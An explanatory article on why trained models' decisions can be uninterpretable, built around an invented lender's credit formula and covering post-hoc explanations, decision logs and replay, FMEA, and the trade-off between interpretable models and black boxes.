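# When a trained model cannot explain its decisions: causes, SHAP and LIME explanations, and decision logs

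## What it means for a model's decision to be uninterpretable

Machine learning makes software from examples instead of written rules. A bank that wants to know which borrowers will fail to repay could ask its staff to write down the warning signs. It could also take the files of several thousand past borrowers, marked with who repaid, and run a procedure that searches for the formula that best links the files to the outcomes. That search is training, and the resulting formula is a trained model. When the bank enters a new applicant's details, the model returns a number or a category, which is its prediction. Each detail entered, such as income or a missed payment, is a *feature*.

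Training does not necessarily produce a readable formula. Some trained models fit on one line, but others contain millions of numbers, and a person who can see all of them may still have no idea why one applicant scored high and another low. This can be true even when the predictions are accurate. A decision is uninterpretable when nobody can give a correct account of why the system reached it, either because the model contains nothing that a person could use as a reason or because nobody kept a record from which to reconstruct its inputs and outputs.

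### A small credit model

An invented lender will serve as the example throughout. It scores loan applications on three features, each of which is either 1 (yes) or 0 (no): D for high debt, M for a recent missed payment, and H for a short credit history. The model is

default risk = 0.10 + 0.20D + 0.10M + 0.05H + 0.30DM

The last term multiplies D by M, so it adds 0.30 only when an applicant has both high debt and a missed payment. The lender declines every application that scores above 0.50. One applicant has D = M = H = 1. Her score is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.75, so the lender declines her application.

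With three yes-or-no features there are only eight possible applicants.

| High debt (D) | Missed payment (M) | Short history (H) | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | decline |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | decline |

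The short credit history adds 0.05 to every score but never changes an outcome, so it helps explain why the score is 0.75 but not why the applicant was declined. The 0.30 comes from the debt and the missed payment together, so any method that gives each feature its own number has to split it between them somehow.

This formula is short enough to understand by reading it. To make it stand in for an opaque model, suppose that the lender rents it from a vendor and that the lender's staff see only the three inputs and the score. Anyone who has the formula can then check the staff's explanations against it, which nobody can do with a real opaque model.

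### The vocabulary of explanations and records

An *interpretable model* is one whose structure a person can read and follow to its output, like the formula above. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. For example, the lender's staff might use a tool that submits altered applications to the vendor's software and records how the score changes. Ward makes much the same distinction in *Interpretability requirements*, guidance for safety engineers from the University of York, saying that the explanation may be the model itself, if it is transparent enough, or an approximate model.

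An *attribution* is a number that assigns part of one prediction to one feature, such as "+0.05 for the short credit history". A *local explanation* covers one prediction, for example that this applicant's debt and missed payment together put her over the threshold. A *global explanation* covers the model's behaviour across many predictions, for example that the lender declines everyone who has both problems and nobody else. Ward expects developers mostly to want global explanations, to improve the design, while end users and accident investigators want local ones.

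SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, compares the case in question with a set of reference cases called *background data*, such as a hundred past applicants. It attributes more of the prediction to this applicant's high debt if few of those applicants had high debt than if nearly all of them did. LIME uses a *surrogate model*, which is a simple model that imitates the complex one. LIME's surrogate imitates it only near one application. For the lender, the surrogate could be a sum of weights for D, M and H, with no joint term.

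*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. "We declined you because of your short credit history" is unfaithful, since the score is still 0.70 when H = 0. *Stability* is how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it or alters the input slightly. A tool is unstable if, for the same application, it puts the debt first in the morning and the missed payment first in the afternoon. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) classifies unfaithful explanations as misleading and warns that they can lead people either to reject the system or to trust it without good reason. It also classifies explanations of wrong predictions as misleading, even when they describe the model's computation accurately.

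A *decision log* is a structured record of a decision's inputs, model version, output and human actions, written when the decision is made. In the loan example, it would contain D = M = H = 1, version 3, the score of 0.75, the result "declined" and the name of the loan officer who confirmed it. *Traceability* is the ability to link an output to the data, model, settings and people that produced it. For example, someone could trace the refusal letter back to the credit report that supplied M = 1 and to the manager who set the threshold at 0.50. *Replay* means running the recorded model on the recorded input to check that it gives the recorded output. If version 3 now returns 0.68 for the same three values, either something else has changed or the log is wrong.

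An explanation estimates what drove a model's output, while a log records what happened, and neither can replace the other. A lender with a complete log but a model it cannot inspect can prove that it ran version 3 on those inputs, but cannot give a reason for the result. If the lender knows the model's formula but kept no log, it can explain how any given inputs produce a score, but cannot tell which values someone entered for a particular applicant last March.

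Published definitions often combine insufficient documentation with a lack of insight into a model's inner workings. *Lack of model transparency risk for AI*, an entry in IBM's risk catalogue, attributes the problem to both in a single sentence. The meanings of the terms also vary. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk, NIST (2021), the US standards institute, used "transparency" for whether the output is enough to judge compliance, "explainability" for whether people can easily understand the model's operations, and "interpretability" for whether the output can support a meaningful decision. Under that last definition, even a model whose inner workings are hidden might count as interpretable if its score was useful.

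### Failure mode and effects analysis

Long before machine learning became common, engineers used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team goes through a product part by part, or a process step by step, and writes down how each can fail, why, and with what result. A *failure mode* is a specific way in which a system fails to do what is required of it, as distinct from the cause and effect of that failure. On a car, the failure mode might be a brake that grips too weakly, caused by a worn pad and resulting in a late stop.

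The team then rates each row for severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number. A high detection rating means the failure is likely to go unnoticed. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) uses an occurrence scale that runs from below 0.01% of cases to above 5%, and a detection scale that runs from below a 0.01% chance of missing the failure to above 20%. In its hospital example, physicians read scans with a model's help. A faulty prediction from a non-robust model is rated 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 10 for detection, which gives a risk priority number of 240. A faulty prediction from broken hardware has a risk priority number of 5.

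For the invented lender, the row for an unexplained decision could look like this. The ratings are as invented as the lender.

| Requirement | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender can say why it declined an application | Nobody can explain the decision | The vendor supplies a score and nothing else | The applicant has nothing to contest; a reviewer cannot tell a sound refusal from a mistaken one | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |

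Occurrence is rated 10 because an uninterpretable model affects every refusal. Detection is rated only 2 because the failure becomes apparent the first time an applicant asks why they were refused.

The 120 is only a rough way to decide what to look at first. A failure with severity 10, occurrence 6 and detection 2 gets the same number, and most people would want to deal with that one first. Mercolli and colleagues themselves call the ratings subjective, expect them to vary widely between raters, and wonder whether multiplying them is meaningful.

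### Where engineers and risk catalogues put the problem

The most direct attempt to apply FMEA to machine learning is the ML FMEA, which engineers from the autonomous-vehicle company Torc Robotics and the testing firm TÜV Rheinland presented in April 2025. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues treat the model as the product of an eleven-step process, from requesting data through training and deployment to analysing feedback from the field. For each step, they list what can go wrong and how to prevent it. The first difficulty they raise is that models often work as black boxes, and engineers who cannot follow a decision struggle to verify the system's behaviour. At Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), Schmitt added that this undermines traditional safety analysis, most of which depends on software being highly deterministic.

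The paper raises the problem of unexplainable outputs but does not include it among the 37 potential failures its main text lists across the eleven steps. The closest is a lack of clear visualisations in step 8, but that concerns charts of overall performance, not single decisions. In step 9, the paper recommends logging predictions to guard against unnoticed declines in performance. Such a log could help to reconstruct an individual refusal, but only if it also held the inputs and the model version.

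The omission probably follows from the method. FMEA finds failures by comparing what a step does with its purpose. The eleven steps have purposes such as validating data and fitting a model, and none is meant to produce reasons for a decision, so FMEA would not count missing reasons as a failure of any step.

Opacity is also missing from a newer table in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), which lists twelve failure modes, from drifting data to test agents that escape their containment. The closest entry is unsound reasoning, where one typical cause is a "post-hoc trace", a chain of reasoning composed after the conclusion. The paper treats whether anyone can audit a decision separately, as a measurement question under governability. Mercolli and colleagues instead treat interpretability as a mitigation that lowers the ratings of other rows. They decline to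 make it a strict requirement because a clinic can adapt its checks around a model of any degree of opacity.

Risk catalogues include uninterpretable decisions more readily, because a problem can be listed once people have written about it as a risk, whether or not it belongs to a process step. *Lack of Explainability* is a full entry in the AI governance framework from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, and has loan approvals among its examples. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, describes the AI Risk Repository at MIT, which sorts more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks into 24 subdomains. Subdomain 7.4 is "Lack of transparency or interpretability", next to the one for systems that lack capability or robustness.

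Both entries describe one kind of harm that arises even if every prediction is right and another that arises only if some are wrong. For the first kind, FINOS mentions firms that cannot justify a decision to a customer or a regulator, and the MIT definition includes mistrust and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable. For the second, FINOS mentions hidden errors and biases, and the MIT definition includes the inability to find and correct errors.

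### A failure in itself, or a condition that hides other failures

Whether an unexplained decision is itself a failure depends on what people require of the system. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that postal-code sorting needs no explanations, because either a bad result has no serious consequences or people have studied the problem well enough to trust the system without them. Explanations are needed when the formal statement of a problem leaves something out, such as how to trade prediction quality against privacy, because they are one way to make the effects of such gaps visible. A lender that owes applicants a reason has failed the applicant with the 0.75 if it cannot say why it refused her, however accurate the 0.75 may be.

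Suppose that the missed payment was never hers. A credit bureau attached someone else's record to her file, so M should have been 0, her score 0.35 and the answer yes. This failure gets its own row, "wrong input leads to a wrongful refusal", with invented ratings of 7 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 10 for detection, which multiply to 280. Opacity did not cause the mix-up, so it is not a hazard here in the sense of *AI Hazard Management* (2023), which uses that word only for root causes. But it removed the most likely way of noticing the error. Had the letter mentioned a recent missed payment, she could have replied that there wasn't one. If enough applicants did so to bring the detection rating down to 6, the product would fall to 168.

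Mercolli and colleagues expect interpretability to lower occurrence and severity. For this lender, nearly all the gain is in detection, at least until someone uses the complaints to get the bureau's records corrected. Safety engineers value explanations for much the same reason. Ward's list of uses includes finding a model's weaknesses and understanding accidents. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), a study of storm clouds in satellite images, argues that models built to be interpretable reveal their failure modes far more completely than post-hoc explanations do, although some tasks are too complex for such a model.

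The choice between the two readings affects what a team will accept as a repair. If the missing reason is the whole problem, any text that satisfies the applicant resolves it, even a false one. That may leave the lender worse off, because a plausible wrong explanation is much harder to notice than a missing one, so the detection rating might go from 2 to 9. If opacity matters only because it hides errors, a team with good accuracy figures can convince itself that few errors remain, and the applicant still gets no answer. The lender needs a row for the missing reason and an honest detection rating in every other row that opacity affects.

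This case also needs both repairs. A faithful explanation would have pointed to the missed payment, but it would have taken M = 1 as given, because the model received that value. Somebody has to trace the value back through the records to find out that it came from a stranger's file.

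## Finding out why a decision cannot be explained

When nobody can tell the applicant who scored 0.75 why the lender turned her down, two questions help to locate the fault. Can anyone reproduce the decision by running version 3 on her recorded inputs and getting 0.75 again? And can anyone state what drove the decision?

The two answers can differ, and each combination calls for a different repair.

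| Can anyone replay it? | Can anyone state what drove it? | The lender's situation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It has version 3, her inputs and the formula | None, beyond testing the stated reason on version 3 |
| Yes | No | It can rerun version 3 and get 0.75, but sees only the score | An explanation, from a readable model or a post-hoc method |
| No | Yes | It has the formula, but nobody saved her inputs | A decision log |
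| No | No | The vendor has replaced version 3, and nobody saved her inputs | A decision log first, then an explanation |

If the lender kept the formula but lost her inputs, staff can still partly explain the decision. Only applicants with D = M = 1 score above 0.50, so unless a loan officer overrode the model, the refusal shows that it received both values. Staff can tell her that high debt together with a missed payment caused the refusal. They cannot say whether her score was 0.70 or 0.75, or whether the M = 1 came from the credit bureau or from a typing error. With a realistic number of features, many different inputs would lead to a refusal, so the outcome would reveal very little about hers.

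If the answer to both questions is no, the decision log has to come before any explanation method. An explanation computed today describes the current model and inputs, and nobody can tell whether it also fits a decision from last March. That decision may never be explainable. The lender can assess the applicant again, but it should not send her a reason derived from the current model as if it explained the original decision.

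A replay should match the score as well as the outcome. If an employee enters H = 0 by mistake, version 3 still declines the application, at 0.70, and a check on outcomes alone would miss the mistake. Some models give different outputs for identical inputs. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), which covers running and evaluating language models, recommends storing the model version, software, hardware and settings with every reported result, but warns that this does not guarantee an identical output. An exact replay may also require the random states and a trace of the requests that the machine processed together. With such a model, a failed replay does not prove that the records are poor. The lender's formula involves no chance, so any difference means that the version, the inputs or the log entry is wrong.

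### Why nobody can state the reason

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state conceals how the model works. The second is technical illiteracy, where the person looking at the code or the model cannot read it. The third is a mismatch between how machine learning optimises over many features at once and how people reason. It matters which of these a lender has, because fixing one can leave another in place. If its vendor discloses the formula, its loan officers may be unable to read it, and even after training they may find that the model has too many parts for anyone to follow.

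The mismatch arises because training usually adjusts the formula to make one number, the error on past cases, as small as possible. With squared error, that number is the average of (outcome − score)² over all past borrowers, where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. Making the formula easier to read does not in itself reduce this error, so training selects a formula with 400 terms over one with five even if its error is only slightly lower. A team that wants a readable model has to make readability a requirement, for example by adding a penalty for every extra term. Otherwise, the project's files will contain accuracy figures but no reasons for decisions, and developers who are asked about one applicant will describe the model's performance on all of them.

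Interactions between features make a decision harder to explain. In the lender's formula, a missed payment adds 0.10 to the score of someone with low debt and 0.40 to the score of someone with high debt, so a missed payment has no single effect on the score. Three yes-or-no features allow four joint terms (DM, DH, MH and DMH), of which this formula uses one. Twenty features allow 1,048,555. Staff usually notice the problem when a rule of thumb fails. For example, an officer who has mostly seen low-debt applicants believes that a missed payment matters little, and then sees one lead to a rejection. To check for an interaction, staff can change the same feature for two different applicants and compare how far each score moves.

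Preprocessing can make even a simple model unreadable. Before training, developers usually convert the raw data into a form that suits the algorithm. Standardisation, a common step, subtracts a feature's average and divides by its standard deviation. If 30% of applicants have high debt, D = 1 (high debt) becomes 1.53 and D = 0 becomes −0.65. A loan officer who reads "debt: 1.53" cannot tell whether that is a ratio, a number of loans or a mistake. Another step fills in missing values, and unless the software marks them, nobody can tell which values the applicant reported and which the software supplied.

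In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) report this problem in all five fields where they had introduced or explained models. In one, child-welfare workers deciding which reports of possible abuse to investigate received a risk score from 1 to 20. The score came from a linear regression, one of the most readable kinds of model, but it had over 400 features. In user studies, most of the workers' confusion and distrust came from the features, and much less from the model or the type of explanation. One feature was "role of child is sibling is FALSE". People had chosen these features by hand and worded them in ordinary English, so a check for readable names would not have caught the problem. In a cybersecurity project, analysts found the raw network logs more useful than the features computed from them.

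The evidence is Zytek and colleagues' own experience with tools they helped to build, but it suggests that replacing the model will not help people who ask what a feature means before they ask why it matters. The lender needs to translate the feature values back into debts and payments, and the team notes that many machine-learning libraries have no functions for this.

Secrecy is easier to recognise, because the lender asks the vendor for an explanation and doesn't get one. The vendor's engineers may know exactly why an application scores 0.75, but the contract gives the lender only the score. How much that matters depends on the number of inputs. The invented lender has only eight possible applicants, so it could submit all eight and work out the formula from the scores. To find the joint effect of debt and a missed payment, it would take the score with both, subtract the scores with each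 alone and add back the score with neither: 0.70 − 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. With 30 yes-or-no features, trying every case would take more than a billion submissions.

Outsiders can also lose access they once had. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) compares two partial releases of the code behind the social network X. In the 2023 design, classifiers made the trust-and-safety decisions, and outsiders could see how those classifiers were built even where X withheld their learned weights. In the 2025 design, some of those decisions depend on labels from the language model Grok. X has published the filters that apply the labels, but outsiders can use Grok only through its interface. X generates each label once and stores it, so an auditor who runs Grok on the same post may get a different label. According to the audit, releasing Grok's prompts and weights would allow closer inspection but would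 not restore reproducibility. Full disclosure might therefore help someone give a reason for a decision without letting them reproduce it.

Sometimes the model's formula is available and short, but the person who has to give the reason cannot read it. Zytek and colleagues observe that decision makers in most fields have no machine-learning expertise, and that the people affected rarely have any and often do not know the field either. If a loan officer cannot explain a refusal, a trained colleague can try with the same material. If she can explain it in five minutes, the loan officer needs training or a clearer presentation, and a new model would waste money.

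### Why nobody can replay the decision

Burrell's three kinds of opacity do not cover a lender that could understand its model but no longer has it. Lenders retrain their models as new data come in, and the simplest way to install a new version is to overwrite the old one.

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, tested how refreshing a credit model changes its decisions, using a model that involves no chance. Han fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, to 5,808 home-equity credit applications released by the credit-scoring company FICO. A refreshed version was fitted to 7,745 records with the same five variables, code and thresholds. On 1,937 further applications, the two versions were almost equally good at ranking risky applicants above safe ones, scoring 0.7901 and 0.7899 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, 23 applications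 got a different decision from the new version. Case 2270 scored 0.5580 under the old version, above the 0.55 threshold for a denial, and 0.5488 under the new one, which meant a referral.

An auditor who has only the new version cannot reproduce that denial. The new score would have led to a referral, so explaining it does not explain the denial. With the old version, Han could reproduce the denial and test the reasons given for it. Han made three separate changes, each to a single input, and each brought the score below 0.55, as expected from the stated reasons.

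All 23 applications had scores within 0.0161 of a threshold, so for most applicants the overwritten version would have made no difference to the outcome. The test covered only one data set and one mild refresh, but the result did not depend much on where the thresholds were. At least 14 decisions changed with each of the 39 pairs of thresholds that Han tried. In daily work, the sign of an overwritten version is a replay that uses the right inputs but returns a slightly different score. A lender that rents its model may see this without having changed anything, because the vendor can update the model on its own schedule.

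Missing inputs are harder to notice, since staff can nearly always find some values to enter. Software often computes features at the moment of the decision from a live source, such as the credit bureau's current file, and then discards them. If the bureau has since removed the stranger's missed payment from the applicant's file, an employee who looks her up today gets M = 0 and a score of 0.35, and may wrongly conclude that the model malfunctioned in March or that someone has changed it since. Version 3 correctly processed the value it received, but the only evidence of that value is gone.

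Thresholds are usually stored outside the model, in a settings file or a set of business rules that other people edit. If the lender's threshold had been 0.72 in March, the lender would have approved an applicant with D = M = 1 and H = 0, whose score is 0.70. A replay with today's threshold of 0.50 would decline her. Because the replay reproduces the score but not the outcome, the discrepancy probably comes from the step that turns the score into a decision rather than from the model.

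An unrecorded human override can look the same as a changed threshold. A loan officer changes "approve" to "decline", and the database keeps only the final status. Replaying the case gives a score of 0.35 and an approval, but the letter in the file is a refusal. An explanation of the score could be perfectly faithful and still be useless to the applicant, because the officer, not the model, refused her. Someone has to check whether the threshold has changed and, if it hasn't, ask the officers what they remember.

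### What teams record in practice

Two studies of developers suggest that these gaps in the records are common, though neither followed individual decisions. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 open-source projects on GitHub. Each project used at least one of 20 software libraries for privacy, fairness, security or explanation, so its developers were probably more interested in these matters than most. Of 5,733 calls to the libraries, 5,120 (89.3%) concerned privacy and only 439 concerned explanation. Counting calls makes explanation look rarer than it was, because the explanation calls came from 47 projects and the privacy calls from only 26.

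Foalem and colleagues also extracted 2,937 logging statements from the code and sorted a random sample of 340 by hand. Almost three quarters (73.2%) recorded no metric and mostly contained general information such as debugging messages. Of the rest, 48 recorded training settings, 17 recorded performance, 15 recorded the model's weights, and 11 were left unclassified. They found that developers were not logging SHAP values or other explainability measures, even though over half the projects used an explainability library. A sample of 340 could easily miss something that occurs in fewer than 1% of the statements.

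A project may also save results without logging them. One credit-risk project wrote its fairness measures to an ordinary data file, which a search for logging statements does not count. The projects are open-source Python code, whose developers may not have to explain decisions to any applicants, so a bank's live system could look quite different. Even if every project had logged its SHAP values, the inputs and the model version could still be missing.

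Foalem and colleagues then surveyed contributors to the projects and received 22 replies, a response rate of 0.8%. Nineteen of the 22 agreed that logging for transparency and explainability is crucial to auditing. This is weak evidence about developers in general, because 59.1% of the respondents were researchers and people who answer a survey on responsible AI probably care about it already. Their answers about their own practice were more informative. One respondent said their logging did not support responsible AI at all because leadership was not committed to it. Another logged only system events and data flow, to fix performance problems and look for leaks.

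In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 people who run models in production. The participants were data scientists, engineers and business staff from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. They described how problems in real incidents had come to light and how they had found the causes.

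These teams mostly captured summary statistics. Six groups tracked figures about predictions, such as the share that were positive, and five tracked figures about the inputs reaching the model, such as how often a value was missing. A lender with such figures could see that refusals jumped on a Tuesday, but not what the model received for one applicant. Only one group reported capturing information about its decision policy, such as the version of the settings that turn predictions into actions. One participant estimated that their company had about a hundred times as many rules as models, and if other companies are similar, this omission is serious. The catalogue of captured information does not include human overrides. But the discussions were about monitoring, so participants may not have mentioned inputs or overrides that their companies keep in a customer database.

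The researchers also describe gaps between what teams record. Four groups lacked measurements at some of the points where one part of the system passes data to another, often across a boundary between teams, so they could see that predictions had changed but not whether the fault lay upstream. Five had no systematic overview of how data and models depended on each other. One of them spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting for how source data entered the system. The group tracked versions of its settings but had not automatically linked them to its alerts. One participant said "our colleagues are our monitoring tool," and in five groups much of the knowledge of what a correct output looks like existed only in people's heads.

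Leest and colleagues relied on participants' accounts and did not check them against dashboards, alert settings or incident tickets, so the teams may record more or less than they described. Even the invented lender would have difficulty at team boundaries. The credit bureau supplies M, the vendor runs version 3, a manager sets the threshold and a loan officer confirms the result. Each of them could keep good records, and the lender might still be unable to replay the refusal if those records don't identify the bureau report, model version and threshold used for her application.

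## Choosing between an interpretable model and a later explanation

Better records would let the lender replay the refusal, but staff who see only a score still couldn't say what led to it. The lender has three options. It can replace the vendor's model with an interpretable one that it trains itself. It can keep the vendor's model and compute post-hoc explanations of its decisions. Or it can do without explanations and rely on validation, which means comparing the model's predictions with outcomes not used in its training.

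### Models that supply their own reasons

A scorecard gives whole-number points for a few facts and adds them up. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), includes a scorecard, built by an algorithm, that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. For example, being 18 to 24 adds a point, and being 40 or over subtracts one. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk of arrest, and a total of 4 means 95.3%. The list of points is the reason for the prediction. The lender could give one point for high debt and one for a missed payment, and decline anyone with two. That scorecard makes the same decision as the vendor's formula for all eight possible applicants.

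A decision tree applies tests in sequence, and the path of results is the reason for its decision. The lender's tree would first check whether debt is high and approve the applicant if it isn't. If debt is high, it would decline applicants who had missed a payment and approve the rest. Rule lists are closely related to decision trees. Rudin reproduces one, from an algorithm called CORELS, that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

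A generalised additive model (GAM) has the form

score = base + f₁(feature 1) + f₂(feature 2) + …

Each function f in a generalized additive model (GAM) is a curve fitted to the data, and anyone can plot it. The curve for income might fall steeply at first and then flatten out, which a single weight could not express. An explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, is a GAM that builds its curves from many small decision trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that listing the contributions gives an exact local explanation, because the prediction is their sum.

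Adding up separate effects works less well when features act together. If past borrowers were spread evenly over the eight types, the additive formula closest to the vendor's, by squared error, would be 0.025 + 0.35D + 0.25M + 0.05H. It gets all eight decisions right, but every score is off by 0.075. It also adds the same 0.25 for a missed payment whether or not the applicant has high debt. An EBM can remove this error by including a term for one pair of features. The vendor's formula can then be written as a small table of default risks.

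| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 10% | 20% |
| High debt | 30% | 70% |

Staff add 5 percentage points for a short credit history and decline any application with a risk above 50%. The applicant is in the bottom right cell, so her risk is 70% + 5% = 75%. The table also shows that neither problem alone would have led to a refusal.

A model in one of these classes can still be hard to read. The 400-feature score that child-welfare workers struggled with came from a linear regression. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) limited their decision trees to six levels because deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes, but even a six-level tree can have 64 endpoints.

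### The argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, and that explaining a black box (a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand) is a poor substitute. She first argues that such explanations cannot be completely faithful. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it misstates the model's output on the other 10%, and an applicant cannot tell whether her case is in that 10%.

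A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while relying on different features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in such data. A surrogate can therefore depend on race even if the original model does not.

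Rudin's other main premise is that black boxes are often little more accurate than interpretable models on structured data with meaningful features, such as tables of debts and payments rather than pixels. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, yet the CORELS rule list had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. In 2018, FICO ran a contest that required entrants to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well on the data, and an additive model from her group won a prize.

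Rudin also expects a readable model to do better in practice than a test on fixed data would suggest. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data. Because the team could interpret the results, they were able to correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions far more than the choice of algorithm did. Mistakes are also more likely on long input forms. If staff mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 factors will contain at least one mistake.

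If a black box is no more accurate than an interpretable model and its explanations are unreliable, there is little reason to use it beyond the vendor's profits. This conclusion follows from its premises, but the premise that a simpler explanation can't be faithful to the model is too strong. It holds for a simple model that stands in for a complicated one on every input, but a short statement about the complicated model can still be entirely correct. For example, "High debt and a missed payment together always lead to a refusal" is true of the vendor's model and much shorter than its formula.

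*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) surveys methods that compute such guaranteed statements, even for some complicated models, such as random forests (combinations of many decision trees). Marques-Silva is as critical of the popular post-hoc methods as Rudin is, and mentions an explanation that fitted both a declined loan and an approved one. "We declined you because of your high debt" also fits both outcomes, since the lender approves people with high debt and no missed payment. But the logic-based methods require the model itself, which a lender that pays only for scores does not have.

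### Many different models fit equally well

Rudin attributes the frequent success of simple models to the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set for a data set contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen distance of the best, such as one percentage point. Because the data are finite, this set can be large, and its members can make different predictions for the same person. A larger and more varied set is more likely to include a readable model. As evidence, Rudin notes that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

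This makes an accurate readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one, and somebody still has to find it. CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ = 0.01, three rules with 20% errors cost 0.23 and ten rules with 15% errors cost 0.25, so the shorter list wins. Such searches are hard in general, although CORELS completed the one for Broward County in under a minute.

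A drawback of the Rashomon effect is that equally accurate models, even readable ones, can give different reasons and decisions. Suppose nearly every past borrower with a missed payment also had a short credit history. A formula that used H in place of M might then fit the data equally well. It would give the applicant a different reason, and it would refuse someone with high debt, a short history and no missed payments, whom the lender now approves. The 23 applications that Han's refreshed credit model decided differently, at almost the same overall accuracy, are a mild example of this effect.

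Rudin regards this freedom as an advantage because experts can choose whichever accurate model makes the most sense to them. An applicant could still ask why the lender chose the model that refused her, and a faithful explanation of that model would not answer her question.

### What an interpretable model costs in accuracy

Several comparisons from 2026 support Rudin's premise about accuracy, at least for EBMs. They mostly use AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a defaulter, above a random negative one. They usually compare EBMs with LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), LightGBM averaged an AUC of 0.9094 across 24 real data sets, while XGBoost and the EBM both averaged about 0.908. The paper's own two models, which are more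 compact, trailed the leaders by an average of 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points across all 40 data sets, some of them synthetic.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found an even smaller difference between an EBM (0.8430) and the best alternative (0.8440). The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the alternative took over 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

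Interpretable models compare less favourably where features interact or the model predicts a quantity. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), XGBoost beat a GAM on 5 of the 10 data sets that involved predicting a category and 12 of the 14 that involved predicting a quantity. Letting a feature's effect depend on other features, as the effect of a missed payment depends on debt, closed a median of 31% of the gap between the GAM and XGBoost for categories and 37% for quantities.

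*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) argues against Rudin. Its black box reached an AUC of 0.917, and a GAM reached 0.900. A predictor built only from the black box's SHAP explanations reached 0.895, so the paper concludes that a team can keep the black box's accuracy and lose little of what a GAM would have shown. But the 0.895 was measured over many cases, and SHAP values that predict well overall could still give the wrong reasons for refusing one applicant.

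The largest gaps appear on the public leaderboard introduced in *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), which uses 51 data sets selected by hand from 1,053. The leaderboard ranks models by Elo rating, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduce the ratings below in *TabAbax*, a report on their own competing model. The last column is calculated from the ratings.

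| Method | Elo rating | Expected win rate against the EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 99% |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1,368 | 70% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,336 | 66% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | – |
| Random forest, tuned | 1,138 | 38% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 17% |

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables, often synthetic ones. It predicts a new case from labelled examples in the user's own table, without further training. These models barely existed when Rudin wrote, and they are still improving. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports a later leaderboard of 109 entries, in which the leader scores 1,998.

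A lender can't judge the size of the wins from a win rate, because a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.1. The leaderboard also estimates how much room for improvement each method leaves. The average is 21.2% for the tuned EBM, 18.1% for tuned XGBoost and 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular, so the EBM's gap to boosted trees is modest, and its gap to the best foundation model is much larger. The EBM does worst at predicting quantities, trailing XGBoost by 317 points, compared with 116 overall. The gap is therefore probably smaller on yes-or-no decisions like the lender's than the table suggests.

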